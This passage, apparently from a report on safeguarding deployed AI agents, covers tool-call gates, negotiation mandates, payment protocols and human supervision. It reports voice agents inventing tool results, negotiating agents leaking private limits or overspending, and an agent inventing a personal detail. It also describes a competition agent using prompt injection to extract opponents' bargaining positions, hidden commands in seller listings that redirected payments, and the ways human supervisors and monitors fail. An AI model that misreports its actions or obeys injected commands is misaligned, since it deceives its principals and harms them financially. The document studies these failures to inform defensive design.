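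A gate also has to allow for callers who change their minds. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, the single audio models began 11% to 42% of their tool calls before the caller had finished speaking. When callers corrected themselves partway through a request, the best agent completed 59% of the tasks and the chained agent 18%. The gate should therefore check each tool call against the caller's final words before releasing it.

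An agent can also give the gate the wrong identity for the person making a request. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that serve several people at once, each with different permissions. The tools accepted whatever identity the agent gave for the requester, so an agent could reach the right result through a call that nobody with permission had asked for. The benchmark counts such calls separately from task success. On a telephone line, a deployer can have the caller type a code that the software verifies without involving the agent.

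Some rules can be built into the tool. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) designed several of the test tools in *DUPLEXWORLD* so that the agent had no way to request the unsafe action. Similarly, a shop could use a refund function that has no field for the amount. The software would take the amount from the order, so the agent could not ask for $800 instead of $80.

None of these gates prevents the agent from misreporting what it has done. He et al. noticed that after callers changed their requests, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live repeatedly invented results for other tools, sometimes before those tools had finished. An output check can catch some of this by blocking phrases such as "your refund has gone through" until the payment system reports success. OpenAI's guidance on testing voice agents recommends tracing each request from what the caller meant, through the tools that ran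 and the resulting records, to what the agent told the caller.

### How often voice agents complete the task

Checks have less to catch when an agent makes fewer mistakes. *τ-Voice*, published in March 2026, tested three commercial voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. They completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. A text model, GPT-5, completed 85%. The researchers examined 91 failures and attributed 79% to 90% of them to the agents and the rest to the simulated callers.

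A streaming check would miss many of these failures. If the agent mishears a name and can't find the account, every sentence it says may be polite and accurate even though the caller gets no help. Accents did the most harm overall, but their effect varied by agent. xAI's agent lost 38% of its clear-audio performance because of them, while Google's was almost unaffected.

Those agents are now out of date. According to an update from the *τ-Voice* team, the best score under realistic conditions had risen to 67% by April 2026, after xAI added explicit reasoning to its voice model. He et al. cite a score of 84.7% for GPT-Live-1 on English tasks, from the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of October, which is about what the text model scored in March. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 similar calls a day would still fail to complete about 150 of them.

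Agents score lower on harder tests. Bhosale and colleagues ran 3,825 conversations in six settings, including banking, healthcare and guiding a pedestrian through a city. The best of five agents, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, met every requirement in 49% of its conversations. In another 29%, it left the records or the pedestrian in the right state but failed another requirement, such as taking the correct steps or saying the right thing. It therefore reached the right state in 78% of its conversations. The study did not include GPT-Live-1.

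GPT-Live-1 was one of the five agents that He and colleagues tested, with a separate model handling its tools. It made every tool call correctly at the first attempt in all the single-tool tasks and in 89% of the multi-tool tasks. But when callers withdrew one of their requests, it dropped the unwanted result only 40% of the time. Across all five agents, the share of conversations in which the caller heard every required result fell from 80% to 59% when the caller added a task partway through.

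In μ-Bench, published in late November, the best agent satisfied everyone's goals and privacy rules in 65% of the tasks that used tools. The benchmark's shared conversations are harder than an ordinary phone call, but a customer-service agent may face a similar conversation when a couple call together about a joint account.

### Debt collection by AI and by people

Benchmarks use simulated callers and stop when the call ends, but Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) followed real borrowers for a year in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* A large Chinese consumer lender used both AI agents and people to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender took a random sample of borrowers who were late for the second time and split it in half. AI agents called one half through the fifth day after the due date, and people took over from the sixth day. People made all the calls to the other half.

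By day 5, the share of overdue debt the lender had collected was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the next 11 months. Borrowers the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

The later human calls therefore made up most of the shortfall, but not all. By contrast, when the first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, repayments caught up within days. This suggests that contact with the AI itself reduced repayments somewhat. Choi and colleagues think a promise to a machine may feel less binding. Among borrowers who answered the first call, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep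 their word.

A second comparison covers debts that the lender left to the AI almost permanently, those with no more than 300 yuan (about $42) outstanding. Compared with debts just above that limit, their shortfall reached 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year.

The results come from calls between 2021 and 2023, and the AI was much simpler than current voice agents. It had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted the borrower's answers into seven categories and replied from a script. 22% of its calls ended because of a long silence. Later agents may do better, as the one in the Philippine job interviews did, although an interview that an applicant wants is very different from a call demanding money.

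The lender's script is also an extreme case of fixed wording. It leaves the agent little room to invent a fee or a promise, and staff can review every line in advance. The agent's calls still went worse than calls made by people, and for some borrowers the effect remained even after a year of calls from people.

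## Limiting what a negotiating agent can concede

The Chinese lender's scripted agent had almost nothing to concede. A negotiating agent has to change its offers in response to the other side, so nobody can approve its exact words in advance.

Minutes or days often pass between offers, so a person could read each message before the agent sends it. But every message reveals information and changes what the other side expects. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 90 for a machine, and its agent offers 70, 80, 85 and then 87.5. No message mentions 90, and a reviewer could reasonably approve all four. But each increase is half the previous one, so a seller who continues the pattern arrives at 90. The buyer also can't easily go back to 80, even though nobody has signed anything.

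Some firms have too many negotiations for people to review each one. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Walmart adopted an automated system in 2022 for supplier contracts that its staff could not have renegotiated one by one. Such a firm has to give its agent a mandate, the set of terms the agent may accept without asking its principal (the person or firm it represents).

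### Price, private information and promises

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000 and will accept no less than $12,000. She tells the agent to keep secret both that minimum and her eagerness to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent agrees, though this is below the owner's minimum, and adds that she seems "pretty motivated". The agent could have done further damage by promising something about the car.

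| What to protect | How the agent could give it away | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The price | It accepts $11,500 | A limit enforced in code |
| Private information | It names the minimum or hints that the owner is in a hurry | Withholding the information from the agent |
| Promises | It guarantees the gearbox | Approved terms, with any deal subject to approval |

The price limit is usually the principal's reservation price, which *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. To enforce the limit, a program must be able to read the offer as a number. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), agents produce their reasoning, message and formal offer separately, so a program can compare the formal offer with the limit before anything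 is sent. The program also has to check the message, because the other side may rely on a sentence that offers 95 even if the formal offer is 85.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026) reduces this risk by settling the price and whether to accept before a separate language model writes the message. The writing model is not allowed to change the decision or add numbers, deadlines or factual claims.

Code can also decide how fast to concede. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared a fixed rule with a language model acting as a freight broker and bargaining with haulage firms. The language model took back an earlier concession 2.64 times per negotiation on average, and the rule never did. The model's instructions deliberately omitted any ban on this, so the test doesn't show that the model would have ignored one. The rule was less flexible, closing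 only 4.4% of negotiations with the most stubborn simulated firms, compared with 32.9% for the language model.

The deployer can protect the buyer's true limit by keeping it from the agent. If the buyer will pay up to 90, the agent can be given a limit of 80 and request increases, which a program that stores the true limit grants or refuses. The deployer should also cap the number of requests, since a seller could otherwise reach the true limit by pushing until the increases stop. The deployer shouldn't withhold everything, though, because an agent that hasn't been told its principal cares more about delivery than price can't trade one for the other.

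The deployer can limit the agent's promises by giving it a list of approved clauses and sending any other wording to a person. The agent can also state at the start that no deal is final until a named manager approves it. This moves the commit point to the manager's decision, although the other side may then hold back its best offer until the manager gets involved.

### What a tight limit costs and what it buys

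Suppose the machine is worth 100 to the buyer and sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly from 60 to 120. If the buyer approaches 60 sellers, 40 of them have a minimum below 100, so a deal with any of these could benefit both sides. A cap of 90 rules out a quarter of these deals, but they are the least valuable ones. If every seller accepted their minimum price, the ten excluded deals would gain the buyer only 50 in total, out of 800 for all 40.

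The benefit of the cap depends on how well the agent bargains. The table shows the buyer's total gain with three hypothetical agents. The first always gets the seller's minimum price, the second settles halfway between that minimum and its own limit, and the third always pays its full limit.

| Limit | Deals | Gain at the seller's minimum | Gain at the halfway price | Gain at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
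| 100 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 750 | 525 | 300 |
| 80 | 20 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

Lowering the limit from 100 to 90 loses 50 with the best bargainer but gains 125 with the middling one and 300 with the worst. Weaker agents should have tighter limits. An enforced limit also prevents disastrous deals, such as buying the machine for 150.

The calculation assumes that the buyer has a use for every machine and that a buyer who misses a deal loses only the gain from it. A factory that has to close without the machine loses far more, while a buyer who needs only one machine and has plenty of sellers to choose from loses little except time.

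### How often agents broke their budgets

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over 50 products drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Both agents had instructions to reject any deal that broke their limit, but no software enforced this.

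Buyer agents went over budget at a rate of 0.36% with GPT-4o-mini, between 2% and 3% with GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and 11.76% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Seller agents sold below cost at rates of 0.31% to 7.91%. Buyers overspent only when their budgets were below the retail price. At the lowest budget, any deal would have broken one side's limit, so the agents should have walked away, but some kept bargaining until they reached the experiment's limit of 30 rounds.

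These models are now old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents with a theoretically rational bargainer in supply-chain negotiations and found that more capable models avoided loss-making contracts more reliably. But even if an agent went over budget in only 0.36% of purchases, a firm that makes 10,000 purchases a year would go over budget 36 times. A program that checks each final price against the budget would block all 36, if it reads the price correctly.

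### How often they gave their limits away

Zhu and colleagues also told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary. Many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted that figure even when it was above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Enforcing the budget would not have stopped these purchases, because they were within it. The deployer also needs a cap at or near the retail price.

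Li and Shi measured leaks more directly. They gave 13 models confidential briefs like the one for the car and had a simulated counterparty press for information or concessions. Some briefs contained other secrets, such as the identity of a witness. Nine models followed most of their principal's legitimate requests. On a set of new briefs, models from this group leaked protected information in 18% of conversations, and in 9% the leak included a private limit such as a minimum price. Three other models leaked in only 1% of conversations but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 82%.

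Li and Shi also wrote seven rules about loyalty to the principal and trained smaller models to behave as if they had received them. Neither method kept both leaks and refusals low, because reducing one increased the other. Withholding the limit avoids this trade-off, since an agent that doesn't know the limit doesn't have to refuse anything to protect it.

An opponent may also attack the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It put commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. The overall winner planned each negotiation in advance and had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting the plan.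 The competition scored deals, satisfaction and speed, so it doesn't show how often agents in general leak information or break their limits.

An agent that reveals its budget doesn't always pay more. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, each of whom had $100 to spend. One agent, whose user had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, said it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75, and they agreed on $65. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, and a professional seller might have started at $100.

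### Taking the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which shoppers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. Every model they tested chose the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. An agent that pays before the other offers arrive can't know whether they are better, though taking the first does no harm if all are equally good.

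When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the shoppers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A deployer could therefore have the payment software wait for three suitable offers, or until a deadline, instead of telling the agent to look at as many offers as possible.

Some simulated businesses also put false claims or hidden commands in their descriptions. The commands often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the shopper's agent used GPT-4o or one of two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A list of approved sellers would limit this damage whichever model the agent uses. Bansal and colleagues did not report how often agents exceeded their budgets or revealed their limits.

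Buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also settled early when they had money to spare. Larger budgets generally brought smaller discounts, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets with the best and worst discounts. This is partly because a buyer who keeps to a low budget can complete only cheap deals. But the agents also tended to accept any price below their budget, which is another reason to give an agent a lower limit than the real one.

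### Instructions and better models

Every agent in the competition used the same model, so their results differed mainly because of their instructions. Agents told to be friendly reached more deals, but agents told to be assertive claimed more in each deal they reached.

Instructions made much less difference in Project Deal. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on whether their items sold or what they paid. Their items sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because of higher asking prices. Instructions may have mattered less here because the employees described their wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes, while the competitors could test and refine detailed strategies.

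The choice of model mattered more. In two of the four parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People didn't notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A deployer therefore can't rely on complaints to reveal a weak negotiator, and should compare its prices with what others pay for the same goods.

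The agents made all 186 deals in the real market without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. One agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. An invented detail like this is harmless among colleagues, but in a sale it could create a legal claim.

### When an agent's words bind its principal

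In common-law countries, a deal usually binds a firm if the firm authorised its representative to make it, or led the other side to reasonably believe that it had. If an agent exceeds a cap on concessions that the other side can't see, the deal may therefore still bind the firm, so the software has to block the acceptance before it goes out.

A firm can also be liable without making a deal, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within days. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

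The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. It found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove that

- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- what the chatbot said was untrue or misleading
- Air Canada had been negligent in saying it
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it
- this had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms without producing them. It had to pay $812.02, which included $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

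Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, and better-drafted terms might have helped the airline. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, so it would also apply to a negotiating agent. Making a deal subject to approval could prevent an unwanted contract, but it might not protect a firm whose agent gives false information that the other side relies on. A car seller's agent should therefore take facts about the gearbox from a record that someone has checked, or say that it doesn't know.

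### Signed payment mandates

A seller dealing with an agent also needs to know what the agent is authorized to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two digitally signed documents. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers how much it may pay and from which account or card.

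If the user is present, they see the finished order and sign both mandates. If not, they sign "open" mandates in advance that set conditions for the order. The agent later fills in a specific order and signs "closed" versions with its own key. An earlier version of AP2 had an Intent Mandate for the user's conditions and a Cart Mandate for a specific order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a user can set, including approved sellers and items, a maximum price, a total budget for repeated purchases and a range of payment dates. Before the user signs, the agent must state its interpretation of what it is supposed to buy. The seller can also require the user to return and confirm the order. Ordinary code must check the conditions, even if the firm doing the checking uses a language model for other work. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the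 task allows, and forbids the agent from using one for a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first.

The maximum price is in the payment mandate, which goes to the firms that handle the payment, and not in the checkout mandate, which goes to the seller. This helps keep the limit private. But the agent drafts both mandates, so it knows the limit and could reveal it in conversation. A seller that processes its own payments might also see the limit when the agent pays, and could use it in the next negotiation.

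A mandate proves that a purchase was allowed, but not that the price was good. In AP2's example, the user authorises up to $200 and the agent buys a pair of trainers for $199. The order would pass every check even if another shop sold the same pair for $150. AP2 covers only the purchase and payment, so it doesn't stop an agent from revealing that its principal is in a hurry, or from agreeing by email to buy only from one supplier for five years.

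### Narrow and wide mandates

A narrow mandate makes sense when the agent bargains poorly, when nobody has tested it against determined opponents, when the deal is hard to undo, or when the principal wouldn't notice a bad price. Bansal and colleagues favour keeping people in control of high-stakes transactions and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

A wide mandate makes more sense when the agent negotiates well and a missed deal is expensive. The best bargainer in the earlier table gained more with a limit of 100 than with either lower limit. In the freight study, the fixed rule lost many deals that the more flexible language model closed with stubborn hauliers. Some deals depend on trading one concession for another, such as a higher rent for a shorter lease, and an agent can't make these trades if each term has its own tight limit. A wide mandate also leaves fewer requests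 for a person to approve.

A mandate can be wide for some terms and narrow for others. The agent buying the machine might be allowed to choose any delivery date in March but not to change who pays for damage in transit. The price limit can also have several levels. The agent could start with a limit of 80, get increases up to 90 from a program, and send anything between 90 and 100 to a manager. Of the 60 sellers, only the ten with minimum prices between 90 and 100 would need the manager's decision, and the buyer could still make the quarter of worthwhile deals that a fixed cap of 90 would lose. But if the manager approves every request, sellers with lower minimums will learn to hold out for more.

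## Human supervisors who watch live and take over

Someone supervising a live phone call or a moving car has to notice a problem without being prompted and act within seconds, whereas a manager asked to raise a buying limit has time to decide. Firms often respond to worries about live tasks by promising that a person will be watching. There are decades of evidence from factories, aircraft and cars on how well this works.

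### Why people watch badly

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and tried to report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described two problems with having people supervise automated plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. The operator therefore takes over at the hardest moments, with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge also argued that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster than a person can, or uses more information. Both problems apply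 to an AI agent that handles thousands of ordinary calls well and then fails on a strange one.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed research on automation complacency, the psychologists' term for monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to pay less attention to more reliable systems.

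### How long a takeover takes

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, of how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an alert or a critical event. The average times from 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds.

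The conditions made a large difference:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds longer |
| The driver is taking over for the second time in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |
| The car alerts the driver, instead of leaving them to notice | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| The alert includes sound, instead of being only visual | 1.41 seconds shorter, in a handful of studies |

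A deployer shouldn't treat 2.72 seconds as a safe allowance. It is an average, so many drivers took longer, and individual times varied more in conditions where the average was high. The car alerted the driver in 486 of the 520 conditions, so the figure mostly leaves out the time it takes to notice a silent failure. Touching the brake is also only the start of a response, and braking may be the wrong response. But drivers took longer when they had more time, so some of the slow results reflect a lack of urgency. Only five of the studies used a real car.

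Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier reviews of how much warning drivers need. One considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

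| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
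| About 2 | Last chance for full braking to stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for a second, without alerting the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which the NTSB considered probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That window is close to the average takeover time in the experiments, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare.

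The operator had been streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed a three-week training course and 73 self-driving trips on that route. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one.

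An automatic brake could have acted faster than the operator. The car, a Volvo, came with one, but Uber switched it off during self-driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the brake would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that recreated the crash with a dummy also found that the brake either prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

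Uber later kept Volvo's automatic braking system on during tests, went back to having two operators in the car, and began monitoring their attention in real time. It also phased out the one-second suppression of braking, which it had introduced because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

### Most alarms are false

False alarms cause trouble for human supervisors too. Suppose a phone agent handles 100,000 calls a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

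- real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998
- all alarms: 2,093, of which 95 ÷ 2,093 = 4.5% are real.

Supervisors have to check about 22 alarms to find one harmful call, and five harmful calls never raise an alarm. If the deployer improves the agent until only 10 calls in 100,000 are harmful, the same monitor still raises about 2,009 alarms, but fewer than 0.5% of them are for harmful calls, so the supervisors' work becomes more monotonous.

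The firm also needs enough supervisors. If the calls are spread over ten hours and each alarm takes two minutes to check, about seven people's worth of work arrives at any time. Seven supervisors would fall behind whenever alarms came in a cluster. A standard call-centre formula, which assumes that alarms arrive at random and that some take longer than others, gives these results:

| Supervisors on duty | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait across all alarms |
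|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 74 seconds |
| 10 | 22% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 6% | 1.5 seconds |

The firm therefore needs about 12 people to do the work of seven, plus cover for breaks. Each would check about 174 alarms a day and find about eight harmful calls.

A second automatic check can reduce the load. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, about 285 alarms remain, and 30% of them are real. Three supervisors could then handle them with little waiting, but the firm would miss nine or ten more harmful calls a day. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same model.

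### When people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the programming agent's requests for permission to act. That alone doesn't prove the users were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, so people seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

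A research firm got stronger evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked with the agent, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because the firm had changed only the text on the screen. Of the testers, 13.6% blocked the command, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

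The testers blocked only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the result. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the automatic check, which it was making the default. The developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

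Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to judge the most doubtful actions after a long period without practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

The figures on interruptions are more encouraging, because they suggest that users were watching at least some of the time. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic reports that about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. However, nobody knows how many bad actions users missed, and these data mostly concern software work, where a late interruption usually does little harm.

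### When the monitor should act by itself

If a person can't meet the timing condition, the monitor has to act without waiting for them. If a supervisor needs 15 seconds to open an alarm, read the transcript and understand the problem, the agent can say another 225 characters in that time.

Whether the monitor should act on every alarm depends on how much it costs to interrupt a harmless call. In the example, the monitor would interrupt 1,998 harmless calls to catch 95 harmful ones, or about 21 for each harmful call. If a brief pause annoys a caller and costs the firm $1, automatic pauses are worthwhile when they prevent more than about $21 of harm per harmful call caught. If ending a harmless call costs $20, that threshold rises to about $420.

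The firm can let the monitor pause the agent mid-sentence or hold a payment on weak evidence, then refer the decision to a supervisor. It should require stronger evidence before the monitor ends a call, unless the possible harm is very serious. Uber did the reverse in Tempe, where its software held back braking in an emergency and relied on a person who had received no alert.

### Remote assistance

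In another arrangement, the machine requests help when it needs it, so no one has to watch it constantly. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works in the company's driverless taxis. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, for example, the car can send a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker sees live video from the car, which they can rewind, and a three-dimensional picture of what its sensors have detected. They can answer the question, ask the car to use a certain lane or propose a path. The car stays in control throughout, continues to monitor the road while it waits, and can reject the answer.

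Waymo's remote workers advise its cars instead of steering them, which makes a delay of a few seconds less dangerous and lets a small staff serve many cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 workers were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Messages typically took 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a centre in America, and 250 milliseconds if the centre was abroad.

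Remote assistance works only if the machine can detect when it needs help. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian but had no way to treat those changes as a reason to alert someone. Language-model agents can also ask for help. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures don't show whether it asked at the right moments.

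The person's answer can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven American companies, describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. None would disclose how often its cars ask for help, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the cars depend on that help.

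### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

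Waymo (2026) told the California regulator in a filing that its cars had no notable problems from noon until about 5 p.m., hours after the first lights failed. Requests to its remote workers then rose far above their usual level. The workers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that entered the area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these involved traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the others. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three cars obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once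 spent 53 minutes on hold.

In a hypothetical example, 70 workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. At 120 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 160, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, and after 15 minutes a car that requests help has 300 others ahead of it and waits more than two minutes. Staffing for an average day is not enough when a single event makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

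Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law. This is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

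Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights, and it can also mark an area as having a power cut. A Waymo manager quoted in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) said that cars in such an area no longer need to ask about dark lights. Similarly, if a payment system fails and 500 of a firm's phone agents ask what to tell their callers, one supervisor could approve a single answer for all of them.

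More staff would not solve every problem of this kind. After a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance, and a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Making live supervision work

Supervisors do best when harm builds up slowly. They may notice that an agent has started giving many callers the same bad advice, or that a negotiation is going badly, in time to change course. They also need the authority to act at once. The Citigroup trader took more than three minutes to cancel the mistaken order after noticing something strange.

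Supervisors also need to have few problems at the same time. Suppose each call an agent handles needs two minutes of a supervisor's attention once every four hours, on average. If a supervisor is watching five calls and one needs help, there is about a 3% chance that another will need help before the supervisor has dealt with the first. With 20 calls, the chance is about 15%. These figures assume that problems arise independently, so the firm also needs a plan for a fault that affects every call.

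Practice helps only if supervisors practice taking over. The Uber operator had made 73 trips, but had mostly sat in the car while it drove itself. In the driving experiments, people who had taken over once did so a second faster the next time, though this shows only a short-term effect. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Phone supervisors could similarly answer some calls themselves and rehearse interrupting an agent.

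The best way to find out whether supervisors are paying attention is to plant test faults. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A phone firm can insert simulated calls in which the agent makes a dangerous mistake, without telling the supervisor which calls are tests. The tests also make problems less rare, which should help people stay alert. The firm should record whether the supervisor noticed each mistake and how long they took to respond.

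If supervisors catch 45 of 50 planted faults in time, their measured success rate is 90%, though the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. At 90%, they reduce harmful mistakes by a factor of ten, the most that the British guidance for industrial plants allows for a low-integrity safeguard. The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6%, would have reduced them by a factor of only 1.16. A deployer who hasn't tested the supervisors should calculate the agent's exposure as if nobody were watching.

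## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

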